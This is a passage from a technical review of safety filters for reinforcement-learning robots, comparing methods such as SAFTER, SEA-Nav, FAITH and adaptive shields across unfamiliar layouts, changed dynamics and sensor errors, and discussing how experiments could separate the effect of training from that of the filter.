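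$$h_i\big(x^{\text{b}}(\tau_k)\big)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every obstacle point } i \text{ and time } \tau_k, \qquad x^{\text{b}}(T)\in S_{\text{term}} .$$

The horizon $T$ is 4 seconds with 20 sample times, which makes 2,400 conditions. To be in the terminal set $S_{\text{term}}$, the robot must have almost stopped and have 0.60 m of extra clearance around its safety outline.

Solving for an action under thousands of constraints is slow, so SAFTER merges all the margins $c_j$ into a smooth minimum:

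$$\operatorname{softmin}(c) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_j e^{-\kappa c_j}\ \le\ \min_j c_j .$$

If the smooth minimum is nonnegative, every margin is nonnegative. With $\kappa = 50$ and about 2,760 margins, the smooth minimum can be lower than the true minimum by up to $\ln(2760)/50\approx 0.16$, which adds some extra caution. The CBF condition on the smooth minimum is a single linear constraint, and the closed-form correction from the first section solves it.

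SAFTER's whole calculation takes 2.5 ms on a desktop graphics card, compared with 30.5 ms for a solver that keeps the constraints separate. Both would fit within the 100 ms between decisions. The saving matters mostly in training, where the solver needs 2.5 seconds for a batch of 100 robots and SAFTER still needs 2.5 ms.

With the published settings, this layer mostly keeps a wide margin around the robot that grows a little with speed. In its model, the speed decays as $v_0e^{-8\tau}$, so a robot at 2 m/s stops within 0.25 m and covers 80% of that distance in the first 0.2 seconds. Nearly all of the 20 samples therefore show a robot that is already standing still. The initial deceleration would be 16 m/s², more than one and a half times gravity, which is too much for feet on an ordinary floor. The 0.60 m of extra clearance has to cover the additional distance a real robot needs to stop. The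 margin also limits which layouts the layer can handle. The enlarged outline extends 0.99 m to each side of the robot's centre, so the terminal condition can't hold in a gap narrower than about 2 m.

A fixed braking manoeuvre is also cautious in another way, because it rejects states in which braking fails but swerving would work. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) instead use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which determines whether any control could prevent a failure. They computed this for 1,000 random obstacle environments and trained a network to estimate it from a LiDAR scan. The safety layer therefore has its own training distribution. They require an extra 0.49 m of estimated safety margin, chosen so that the network overestimates the margin by more than that in at most 1% of cases like those in their validation data. This 1% bound does not cover other kinds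 of layout.

### SAFTER's maps and scores

Cinun and Hu tested a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The policy sends velocity commands ten times per second to a separate walking controller, which stays fixed. The policy receives LiDAR readings up to 5 m away, the position of the goal relative to the robot, the robot's velocity and recent commands. It has no map, so it must react to obstacles as they come into range.

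The five training maps are squares of 15 by 15 m with rows of cylinders 0.6 m in radius. Each map has 200 fixed combinations of start and goal. The three unseen maps change them as follows:

- **Low Shift** keeps the rows, adds obstacles and swaps the start and goal areas.
- **Medium Shift** has a similar number of obstacles but narrower passages between the rows.
- **High Shift** mixes obstacles of different sizes, includes a square one and leaves still tighter gaps.

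Each checkpoint ran 500 simulated episodes on each unseen map. An episode ended in failure if the robot touched an obstacle or the boundary wall, or fell over. A real Go2 then crossed each of two obstacle arrangements 30 times with every method tested on hardware.

The table gives success rates in percent with each method's layer switched on. CBF-QP and CBF-CF are SAC policies with current-state CBF layers, where CBF-QP uses a solver and CBF-CF uses a closed formula. The variant bCBF-LSE-QP has the same merged condition, backup manoeuvre and terminal set as SAFTER but finds the correction with a solver. A dash means Cinun and Hu report no score.

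| Controller | What the layer checks | Training maps | Low | Medium | High | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | backup manoeuvre | 99.7 | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| bCBF-LSE-QP | backup manoeuvre | – | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | – | – |
| CBF-CF | current state | 90.1 | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| CBF-QP | current state | – | 58.8 | 43.2 | 18.0 | – | – |
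| SEA-Nav | current state | 91.2 | 93.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| CBF-RL | current state | 84.8 | 61.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| SAC, no layer | nothing | – | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Scores on the training maps were a poor predictor of scores on the other maps. SEA-Nav and CBF-CF were about one point apart on the training maps but 34 points apart on the High map, where SEA-Nav did worse than a policy with no safety layer. On the Low map, SEA-Nav improved slightly while CBF-RL lost 24 points, so the severity of the shift depended on the method. CBF-RL came second to SAFTER on the first real map but never reached the goal on the second.

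Speed may explain part of SEA-Nav's collapse. Its successful runs on the Low map averaged 11.6 m in 13.7 seconds, about twice as fast as SAFTER's 12.7 m in 30.7 seconds. A faster robot needs more room to stop and turn, and the High map has less room.

The comparison among the SAC policies is more informative about the layers. On the High map, CBF-QP succeeded in 18.0% of episodes, barely more than SAC without a layer at 17.4%. CBF-CF, which like CBF-QP checks only the current state, reached 33.8%. Both versions with a backup manoeuvre exceeded 60%. They also learned faster, reaching 90% success in training after about 4.1 million steps, while SAC without a layer needed roughly 5.9 million and the versions that check only the current state needed roughly 6.2 million.

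Cinun and Hu credit the backup test for this advantage and point out that SAFTER takes wider detours around obstacles. But the 0.60 m of extra clearance would also widen the detours. Cinun and Hu report no run of a current-state filter with the same clearance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of foresight from that of a bigger margin. If the bigger margin accounts for most of the advantage, engineers could get much of the benefit from a far simpler layer.

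Cinun and Hu also write that SAFTER outperformed the baselines, but bCBF-LSE-QP was 6 points better than SAFTER on the High map and slightly better on the Low map. It was 13.6 points worse on the Medium map. The two layers enforce the same condition, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

Even with its safety layer on, SAFTER failed in 38.6% of episodes on the High map and never timed out. Cinun and Hu's guarantee covers an idealized robot under continuous control, but not the time between decisions, the walking controller's errors or obstacles hidden behind others. The failure rate combines collisions, falls and wall contacts, so it doesn't show which of these gaps caused the failures.

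### The layer-off test stopped at the training maps

Cinun and Hu also ran four of the trained policies without their safety layers, but only on the training maps. The table shows how the results changed.

| Controller | Success, on → off | Failures, on → off |
|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% → 95.1% | 0.3% → 4.9% |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% → 89.7% | 8.8% → 10.3% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% → 84.3% | 9.3% → 9.8% |
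| CBF-CF | 90.1% → 76.6% | 8.0% → 20.7% |

CBF-CF depends most on its layer. Without its layer, SAFTER's success rate drops only slightly, although it fails about 16 times as often. Removing the layer from CBF-RL or SEA-Nav hardly changes the results on these maps, either because the policies rarely need it or because it doesn't prevent the failures that occur.

The scores do not show how the policies would perform on unfamiliar maps without their safety layers. SAFTER's 61.4% on the High map could come from a policy that handles tight gaps well or from a layer that repeatedly corrects it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests the current policy without the filter on 50 episodes every 10,000 training steps, but the episodes use the training scenes, so these checks don't measure performance on unfamiliar maps either. They are still useful because they show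 that the unfiltered policy at first collides in almost every episode, while the filtered training runs never do.

### The gradient and the correction reward

Cinun and Hu varied two parts of the training and repeated the tests on the unseen maps: the layer's derivative (the Jacobian from the section on training) and the reward term that penalizes corrections. In the "identity" version, the robot executes the same corrected actions, but the policy update treats the correction as if it had changed nothing. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by timeouts and failures in brackets.

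| Derivative | Penalty on corrections | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | 98.8 (0.0, 1.2) | 88.6 (0.0, 11.4) | 61.4 (0.0, 38.6) |
| Exact | no | 95.6 (4.2, 0.2) | 94.4 (3.8, 1.8) | 76.2 (3.2, 20.6) |
| Identity | yes | 89.8 (0.0, 10.2) | 41.6 (0.0, 58.4) | 6.2 (0.0, 93.8) |
| Identity | no | 76.8 (0.0, 23.2) | 9.0 (0.0, 91.0) | 2.0 (0.0, 98.0) |

The exact derivative matters far more than anything else in the experiment. Without the penalty, replacing it costs 85.4 points on the Medium map.

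This is surprising given the earlier worked example, where the exact derivative left the policy stuck and the identity would have led it to the best action. But the best action in that example was safe. Suppose instead that the best value of the first component is 0, while the layer requires at least 0.5. With the identity, every update lowers the proposed value further, although the robot keeps executing 0.5. The exact derivative prevents these useless updates. A robot whose goal lies behind an obstacle is often in this situation, so proposals that drift far outside the safe range are a plausible cause of the poor scores. If so, the penalty should help the identity version by pulling the proposals back, and it does raise success on the Medium map from 9.0% to 41.6%. Cinun and Hu did not test this explanation directly.

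With the exact derivative, the penalty helps on the Low map and hurts on the harder ones. Removing it raises success by 5.8 points on the Medium map and by 14.8 on the High map, where failures fall by nearly half. A few episodes time out without the penalty, which would fit a policy that relies more on the safety layer to restrain it and so sometimes gets stuck where it would otherwise have crashed. Averaged over the three maps, the version without the penalty succeeds in 88.7% of episodes, and the version that Cinun and Hu present as SAFTER succeeds in 82.9%.

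The layer-off scores above are for the version with the penalty. In the quadrotor and docking experiments, penalizing corrections generally made policies less dependent on the layer. If the same is true here, designers may have to choose between a policy that performs better in new layouts and one that performs better when the layer fails. A layer-off test of the version without the penalty would show whether they face this choice, but Cinun and Hu report none.

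### SEA-Nav in its own rooms

Chen and colleagues tested SEA-Nav in random 10 m by 10 m rooms, with 300 trials at each occupancy level. OCR is Lin and colleagues' learned filter.

| Controller | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 100.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| SEA-Nav without its CBF layer | 97.7% | 90.0% | 74.3% |
| SEA-Nav without the loss for extreme or jerky commands | 96.3% | 82.3% | 57.0% |
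| OCR | 95.3% | 67.3% | 56.0% |

The benefit of the CBF layer grew from 2.3 points in the easy rooms to 15.7 in the hard ones, so testing only in easy rooms would have missed most of it. The variant without the layer was also trained without it, so this result compares training methods and doesn't show what happens when the layer is removed from a controller trained with it. The loss that discourages extreme or jerky commands contributed more than the layer did.

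SEA-Nav succeeds in 90% of trials at one team's hardest level and in none at the other's. The hardware results also differ. Chen and colleagues report at least 90% success on each of four real courses, with ten trials per course and passages as narrow as 0.6 m. In Cinun and Hu's tests, SEA-Nav's success rates were 56.7% and 13.3%. Each team's system did best overall in that team's own tests, which is common when a method's designers also design its test.

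SEA-Nav's layer is also not hard in the strict sense. To avoid extreme corrections between two close walls, Chen and colleagues add a damping term $\epsilon_d$ to the denominator of the closed-form correction:

$$u^{\text{exec}} = u^{\text{prop}} + \frac{b-a^{\top}u^{\text{prop}}}{\|a\|^2+\epsilon_d}\,a .$$

Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon_d = 1$, and $\|a\|$ is at most 1, so the layer makes up at most half of the shortfall. In the earlier example, where the robot may approach an obstacle at up to 0.5 m/s and proposes 1 m/s, this layer would let it go at 0.75 m/s. They say that the layer gives no certified guarantee. The layer's zero on the High map is therefore weak evidence against hard safety layers.

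"Success" doesn't mean the same thing in both studies either. Cinun and Hu end an episode at the first collision. Chen and colleagues count collisions separately and include trials that later succeed, so SEA-Nav could have 100% success and 10% collisions on the same real course. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the simulated robot arm can pass through a pillar, and its success rate stays near 100% even when it collides in 80% of episodes. Chen and colleagues also stop a trial after 30 seconds, which would have turned many of SAFTER's successes into timeouts, although SAFTER's maps are also larger.

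### How far the layout evidence reaches

Cinun and Hu's simulated evidence on new layouts comes from three hand-drawn maps. Five hundred episodes on the High map give a fair idea of how SAFTER performs there, but they cover only one layout. Nobody outside the team appears to have replicated the results.

All of Cinun and Hu's obstacles stand still on flat ground. SAFTER's layer relies on the obstacles being still, because it holds every obstacle point fixed while it simulates the next four seconds. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m in that time. Chen and colleagues sent a pedestrian across the real robot's path at that speed. SEA-Nav reached the goal in nine of ten trials and collided in two.

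A better test would use many random maps at each level and test every policy with every layer. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) comes close to this. It runs each combination of policy, filter and scene 100 times and counts collisions with fixed objects, collisions with a person and timeouts separately. The same design could pair SAFTER's policy with a current-state filter, and SAFTER's layer with a policy trained without a safety layer. The scores would then show how much of the 61.4% comes from the policy and how much from the layer.

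## Changed dynamics, disturbances and sensor errors

A robot in an unfamiliar room still brakes and turns as before, so a safety layer that detects the obstacles can correctly predict where each action leads. Worn brakes, a slope or a misaligned sensor make that prediction wrong. A dangerous action may then pass the layer's check, and the log can look normal until the robot crashes.

### One metre from a wall

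A robot drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 1 m away. Its safety layer assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Stopping then takes $2^2/(2\cdot 2) = 1$ m, exactly the available gap, so the layer certifies the state as recoverable. If the brakes really deliver only 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m. Braking fully over the one metre it has, it hits the wall at

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2cg} = \sqrt{2^2 - 2\cdot 1\cdot 1} \approx 1.41\ \text{m/s}.$$

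Other errors can make the same check wrong even when the brakes work perfectly. The distance sensor may read 0.2 m too long. The braking command may arrive 0.1 s late, by which time the robot has travelled another 0.2 m. A slope may accelerate the robot forwards by 0.5 m/s², leaving a net deceleration of 1.5 m/s².

To stay safe despite such errors, the layer has to demand more room. Let $T$ be the longest delay, $c_{\min}$ the weakest braking, $w_{\max}$ the strongest push, $e$ the largest distance error and $\hat g$ the measured gap. The robot can certainly stop if

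$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2(c_{\min}-w_{\max})} + e \ \le\ \hat g .$$

The table shows how fast the robot hits the wall if the layer ignores an error, and how fast it may drive at a measured gap of 1 m if the layer allows for it.

| Error | Impact speed without a margin | Permitted speed with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| Distance reads 0.2 m too long | 0.89 m/s | 1.79 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s late | 0.89 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
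| Slope pushes at 0.5 m/s² | 1.00 m/s | 1.73 m/s |
| Brakes deliver half | 1.41 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| All four | 1.84 m/s | 0.85 m/s |

Allowing for all four errors cuts the robot's speed by more than half, even when everything works. A margin also keeps the robot out of narrow passages, as SAFTER's extra clearance does.

The distance error and the delay have the same effect at 2 m/s, but the distance lost to the delay grows with speed while the distance error stays constant. At 0.5 m/s, only 5 cm is lost, so the delay can be easy to miss in slow, cautious trials.

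### A model that is wrong by design

Engineers also simplify the layer's model on purpose. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained policies through a CBF layer that treats velocity as directly controllable, on a system whose acceleration cannot exceed 1. The position has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward encourages the policy to leave that range. The layer limits the speed of approach to $\alpha$ times the distance to the boundary. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 99.95% of episodes were safe, and with $\alpha = 3$ none were. As in the previous section's example of a robot with momentum, the layer with $\alpha = 3$ lets the system approach the boundary too fast to stop.

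They put the same kind of layer on their simulated humanoid as it walked near the protected area. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the layer more cautious. Each row covers 4,096 episodes.

| Layer | Safe episodes | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2428 |
| Simplified CBF, $\alpha=5$ | 94.80% | 2373 |
| Simplified CBF, $\alpha=1$ | 99.71% | 2362 |
| Simplified CBF, $\alpha=0.1$ | 99.95% | 2182 |
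| Simplified CBF, $\alpha=0$ | 99.95% | 2094 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2365 |

A safety layer with a crude model is about as safe as the learned filter if it is conservative enough. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 cut unsafe episodes from about 12 to 2 but also reduced the return by nearly 8%. FAITH was as safe without that loss, which is the main argument for a more accurate layer.

### Worst cases estimated from data

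A margin is only as good as the error bound behind it. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get theirs from samples, for systems with a finite number of states. Suppose the robot has tried an action $N$ times and never slipped. A shield built on the plain estimate treats slipping as impossible. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for an unknown probability, instead has the upper end

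$$1-\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the truth. With $\tau = 0.05$, this is 31% after 10 tries, 3.6% after 100 and 0.37% after 1,000. The intervals in the real shield are wider still, because it divides a total error chance of 5% among all the transitions in the model.

Besides planning for the worst values in these intervals, the shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of a future violation that the policy is still allowed. It permits an action if the worst-case expected budget needed afterwards is no larger than the current budget. Suppose the current budget is 5%, and an action leads with a probability of at most 10% to a state where even the safest behaviour fails 30% of the time, and otherwise to a completely safe state. In the worst case the action needs 10% × 30% = 3%, so the shield permits it. Tracking the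 budget keeps small risks from accumulating over many actions, as they can under a fixed threshold per action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. In their Pacman game, a ghost moves toward the player with a probability of 40% at each step and otherwise moves at random. The player has to avoid it in 95% of episodes. In a slippery version, 10% of moves go wrong and the required rate is 50%. Each reported safety rate comes from 15 episodes in each of three training runs, which is enough to expose a shield that fails often but not enough to confirm a 95% safety rate.

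These experiments test the effect of limited knowledge about an environment that stays the same. If the environment later changes, a shield built from more data can be less robust, because its interval is narrower. If 10 of 100 moves slip, the 95% interval for the slip rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If 2,000 of 20,000 slip, it runs from 9.6% to 10.4%. When a wet floor later raises the slip rate to 15%, only the guarantee based on the smaller sample still covers it. An engineer who expects wet floors has to widen the interval deliberately.

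Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield as the agent gathers data. They distinguish robust shields, which use the worst value in each uncertainty interval, from optimistic ones, which use the best. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it. Blocking the action is safer at the time, but it prevents the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the interval.

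Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change. If it does change, an estimate that counts all past transitions adjusts slowly. After 1,000 moves at a slip rate of 10% and then 100 at 30%, the estimate is only 11.8%.

### Estimating the dynamics while driving

Ice is a condition that a driver notices within seconds from how the car responds. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, give a safety layer a similar ability. They first train a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ on many versions of the robot, with different masses and frictions. During use, the layer predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

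$$\hat x_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(x_t,u_t),$$

and finds the weights $b_i$ by least squares from the transitions it has just observed. Only the weights change, so the adjustment takes little computation. The policy receives the weights too and can adapt its driving.

When the robot is close to a hazard, the layer draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. With $\nu$ for the predicted clearance, an action passes if

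$$\nu(\hat x_{t+1}) - 2L\,\Gamma_t > 0 .$$

$\Gamma_t$ bounds the prediction error, and $L$ bounds how fast the clearance can change with position. The factor of 2 covers one error in the robot's position and one in the obstacle's. The layer picks at random among the passing actions with the highest scores.

The layer sets the error bound by *conformal prediction*. It sorts the model's $n$ most recent prediction errors and uses the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as the bound. For a target failure rate of $\delta = 2\%$ and 99 past errors, this is the 98th smallest. If all orderings of the errors are equally likely, the next error exceeds the bound at most 2% of the time. A robot's errors don't meet this condition, because each state depends on the one before, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that recalibrates the bound as the robot runs.

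The layer must record some errors before it can compute a bound (at least 49 for a 2% target), and Kwon and colleagues collect them over the first 100 steps of every episode. The layer has no error margin during those steps, although a robot may need one most when it has just encountered new conditions.

If the error bound holds at the stated rate, the long-run share of unsafe steps is provably at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average probability that no action passes. With $\delta = 2\%$, the limit rises from 2% to 6.9% if no action passes on 5% of steps. The theorem does not bound $\bar\epsilon$, so an experimenter has to measure it.

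### A test of the adaptive shield

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Two robots, Point and Car, had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. In each training episode, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The shifted tests used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The six competing methods received the true factors as an input, while the adaptive shield inferred them. The main version combines the shield with an extra training term that steers the policy away from costly actions.

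In the plots of the shifted tests, this combination had high returns and few violations on all tasks. Two other methods, CPO and Saute, also had few violations but lower returns. Each method had three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

It is hard to tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the shield itself. The shifted tests change the layout and the dynamics together, and both the policy and the layer adapt. None of the six competitors is the same shield with its weights frozen, which would isolate the value of adapting. Giving the competitors the true factors may also help them less than it seems, because a network trained on factors up to 1.7 has never received 2.5 as an input.

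The shift can be less severe than the parameter ranges suggest. A robot that brakes by sliding friction decelerates in proportion to friction times gravity. Scaling one by 0.2 and the other by 2 puts both outside the training range, but the product of the factors is 0.4, well within the 0.09 to 2.89 covered in training. Scaling both by 0.15 gives 0.0225, a quarter of the weakest braking in training. Logging the stopping distance in each episode would distinguish the two cases.

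On 200 episodes with unfamiliar factors, the weighted networks predicted the next state about as accurately as models that received the true factors.

For the training conditions, the table gives the share of steps with a violation for two setups of RCPO, a penalty-based method. In the first, RCPO received the true factors. In the second, it did not receive them but used the shield and the extra training term. The ranges cover four versions with 5 to 50 candidate actions.

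| Task | RCPO | With shield and training term |
|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% |

Across all eight tasks, the shielded version had fewer violations in 19 of 32 comparisons. That is a weak result for a safety layer, although matching a method that knows the true factors is still an achievement. With PPO-Lag as the base algorithm instead, the gain on the Point robot's circle task was much larger, with violations falling from 13.38% to between 2.03% and 4.25%.

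Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear pattern in the number of candidates to large prediction errors. The short horizon is another plausible cause. The shield typically predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors accumulate over longer predictions. At 50 steps per second, the robot in front of the wall covers 8 cm in two steps but needs a metre to stop.

### When no action passes

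A strong shove or a hazard detected late can put the machine in a state where every action fails the safety check, but the layer must still output an action. Kwon and colleagues' shield executes the candidate with the best score, even if that score is negative. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose safety probability is within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the best. If three actions carry risks of 8%, 9% and 30% and $\kappa$ is 2 percentage points, the agent may choose either of the first two.

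Layers that solve an optimization problem often use a *slack variable* $s$ instead, which lets the solver relax the constraint at a price:

$$\min_{u,\;s\ge 0}\ \|u-u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \rho\,s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{\top}u \ge b - s .$$

The problem now always has a solution if the actions have no other limits, but the layer is no longer strictly hard. For $\|a\|=1$, it corrects only the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of any shortfall, even when a full correction is available. In the earlier example, where the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s and the controller proposes 1 m/s, the layer outputs 0.505 m/s when $\rho = 100$. With $\rho = 1$, the slack variable has exactly the same effect as the damping term in SEA-Nav's layer.

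A linear penalty, $\rho\,s$, instead gives the full correction if $\rho$ is at least twice the shortfall, and only part of it if $\rho$ is smaller. The solver reports success on every step in both cases, so an experimenter has to log $s$ to know how often the constraint was relaxed.

FAITH applies the linear version to a learned filter. A second network, the *safety critic*, estimates $Q(x,u)$, the peak harm if the machine takes action $u$ now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Zhang and colleagues train the filter to minimize

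$$\|u^{\text{exec}}-u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;Q(x,u^{\text{exec}})+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is now a safety margin. If some action is safe, a large $\lambda$ makes the filter choose one close to the proposal. If none is, the second term stays positive everywhere and pushes the filter towards the least harmful action, so the filter needs no separate emergency mode.

The system with acceleration limited to 1 allows an exact check of this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues drew starting positions and speeds evenly between −1 and 1, which makes about one start in twelve unrecoverable (350 of the 4,096 in the test). Full braking from these starts overshoots the boundary by 0.15 on average, and FAITH overshot it by an average of 0.1499. Every run from a recoverable start stayed safe.

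With the weight $\lambda$ at half its normal final value, 99.99% of the recoverable starts stayed safe, but at a quarter only 0.01% did. This sudden drop is consistent with the threshold in a linear penalty, below which the filter stops short of the full correction on every approach.

In the humanoid shove test described earlier, FAITH kept only 38 more of the 4,096 episodes safe than the simplified CBF layer at $\alpha=0$. The gap could be chance, and the CBF layer had the higher mean return (115.5 compared with 80.0). Because the shoves were part of the training task, the test measures how well the filter handles a familiar disturbance. Zhang and colleagues report no trial with stronger shoves or a heavier robot than in training.

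### Learned critics away from their data

A safety critic fitted to samples can be wrong where samples are scarce. The critic in FAITH is especially prone to this error because it is trained to predict what would happen if the machine switched to its safest behaviour. A task policy that rarely behaves this way produces few examples, so the critic must extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues address this by letting a backup policy, trained to minimize harm, take control in some training episodes, and by storing the results for the critic.

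Without these backup runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 83.87% on the limited-acceleration system and to 97.66% on a Safety Gym driving task. The 83.87% average has a standard deviation of 27.92 points. If that is the spread over the three training runs, two runs were almost perfectly safe and the third was safe in about 52% of episodes. A team that trained only once could have missed the problem or assumed it was typical.

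Discounting adds an error that more data cannot remove. To stabilize training, the critic weights later harm by a factor $\gamma_h$ slightly below 1. Take a state with a harm value of −1, meaning comfortably safe, that leads unavoidably to a violation of 0.2 after $n$ steps. If the harm value stays at −1 until then, the discounted critic gives it the value

$$-1 + 1.2\,\gamma_h^{\,n}.$$

With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, this is negative for $n \ge 19$, so the critic accepts a state from which a violation is already unavoidable. The margin $\delta$ can catch some of these cases. Zhang and colleagues call the learned condition a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

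Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use a different remedy. They treat regions where their learned dynamics models are uncertain as unsafe, measuring uncertainty by how much the predictions of an ensemble trained on the same data disagree. The safety filter is trained inside these models to avoid both failures and regions of strong disagreement. As the robot collects data, the models agree over a larger region and the filter becomes less restrictive. On a cart with a pole and a simulated two-legged walker, the method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe methods.

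That result concerns exploration, where the danger lies in unfamiliar states. Changed dynamics can be harder for an ensemble to detect. After the brakes wear out, the robot's speeds and commands are still familiar, so all the models predict the same outdated stopping distance. Comparing predictions with observed outcomes, as Kwon and colleagues do, reveals the change.

### Whose reading is wrong

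In a filtered controller, the policy and the layer each receive a reading of the state. With $y^{\pi}$ for the policy's reading, $y^{F}$ for the layer's and $w$ for outside disturbances,

$$u^{\text{prop}}_k=\pi(y^{\pi}_k),\qquad u^{\text{exec}}_k=F(y^{F}_k,u^{\text{prop}}_k),\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u^{\text{exec}}_k)+w_k .$$

An experimenter can therefore disturb the plant ($f$ or $w$), the policy's reading or the layer's reading, and each choice tests a different part of the system. The robot in the earlier example approaches the wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Suppose a careful policy starts to brake when it reads 1.2 m, and the layer steps in at 1 m. The sensor error in the table adds 0.3 m to the reading.

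| What the experimenter disturbs | Where braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 m, by the policy | stops 0.2 m from the wall |
| Policy's reading | 1.0 m, by the layer | stops just at the wall |
| Layer's reading | 1.2 m, by the policy | stops 0.2 m from the wall |
| Both readings | 0.9 m, by the policy | hits the wall at 0.63 m/s |
| Brakes, reduced to 1.5 m/s² | 1.2 m, by the policy | hits the wall at 0.63 m/s |

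Disturbing either reading alone causes no crash, because the other component compensates. On a real robot, both readings usually come from the same sensor, so the fourth row, where both are disturbed, is the realistic case. Testing each reading separately would not have predicted its result.

Separate tests help identify causes. If only the policy's reading is wrong, a hard layer whose assumptions hold should still prevent every violation. The test then measures lost task success and extra interventions, and any collision points to a fault in the layer. If only the layer's reading is wrong, the result depends on the policy. A policy that leaves all braking to the layer would hit the wall at 1.10 m/s in the third row. This test is therefore a milder form of switching the layer off. It should include errors in both directions, because a layer that underestimates distances causes needless stops,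 which show up as timeouts.

Most published tests disturb the plant. Yang and colleagues add velocity noise, Zhang and colleagues apply shoves, and Kwon and colleagues change masses and frictions. The adaptive shield would probably not detect a constant sensor error, because it compares predicted readings with observed ones. If the sensor always reads 0.3 m too long, both contain the same error and the difference stays small.

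Sensor delay deserves its own test. On Zhang and colleagues' physical humanoid, the LiDAR delivers 10 scans per second while the controller acts 50 times per second, so each scan is used for five decisions and is up to 0.1 s old before any processing time is added. The training simulation computed the laser readings exactly. The physical robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the protected boxes after a strong one, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rates and did not quantify the effects of sensor noise or delay. Because their policy and filter are separate networks, an experimenter could delay the scan in simulation for each one alone and then for both.

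## Hard safety layers compared with penalty-based training

The main argument for penalties is that if a sensor error causes the safety layer to fail, only the policy can still prevent a crash. A policy penalized for collisions may have learned to keep its distance, while one that has always had a safety layer may not have. The main argument for hard layers is that a penalty teaches the policy to be safe only under the conditions it trained in.

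### Eight cells at every level of shift

To compare the two approaches, an experimenter needs to vary the training method separately from whether the safety layer is on during deployment. The experimenter can train the policy with a penalty, a layer, both or neither, and then run it with the layer on or off. That makes eight combinations, or 24 with three levels of shift. Training takes most of the compute. With ten training runs per method, the experimenter trains 40 policies and then tests each one in six conditions, with the layer on and off at each level of shift.

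The success rates in this table are invented:

| Training | Familiar, layer off | Familiar, layer on | Shifted, layer off | Shifted, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 90% | 30% | 55% |
| Penalty | 92% | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Layer | 40% | 98% | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 93% | 98% | 72% | 82% |

A common comparison sets a filtered controller against a penalty-trained policy without a layer, here 98% against 92%. That changes the training and the deployment at once. Write $M(T,D)$ for the score after training $T$ (L for layer, P for penalty) with the layer in state $D$. The difference then splits into two parts:

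$$M(L,\text{on})-M(P,\text{off}) = \underbrace{M(L,\text{on})-M(P,\text{on})}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{M(P,\text{on})-M(P,\text{off})}_{\text{layer in use}} .$$

In familiar conditions, training with the layer and the layer itself each add 3 points. Under shift, training with the layer subtracts 20 points and the layer itself adds 10, for a total of −10. The layer is therefore useful in both conditions, but training with it is a serious mistake if conditions change. Comparing only the 98% and 92% figures would not reveal either result.

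Leaving out the first row causes a different error, which is to credit training with the layer for the full rise in success from 50% to 98%. A policy trained with neither the layer nor a penalty already reaches 90% once the layer is added, so training accounts for only 8 of the 48 points.

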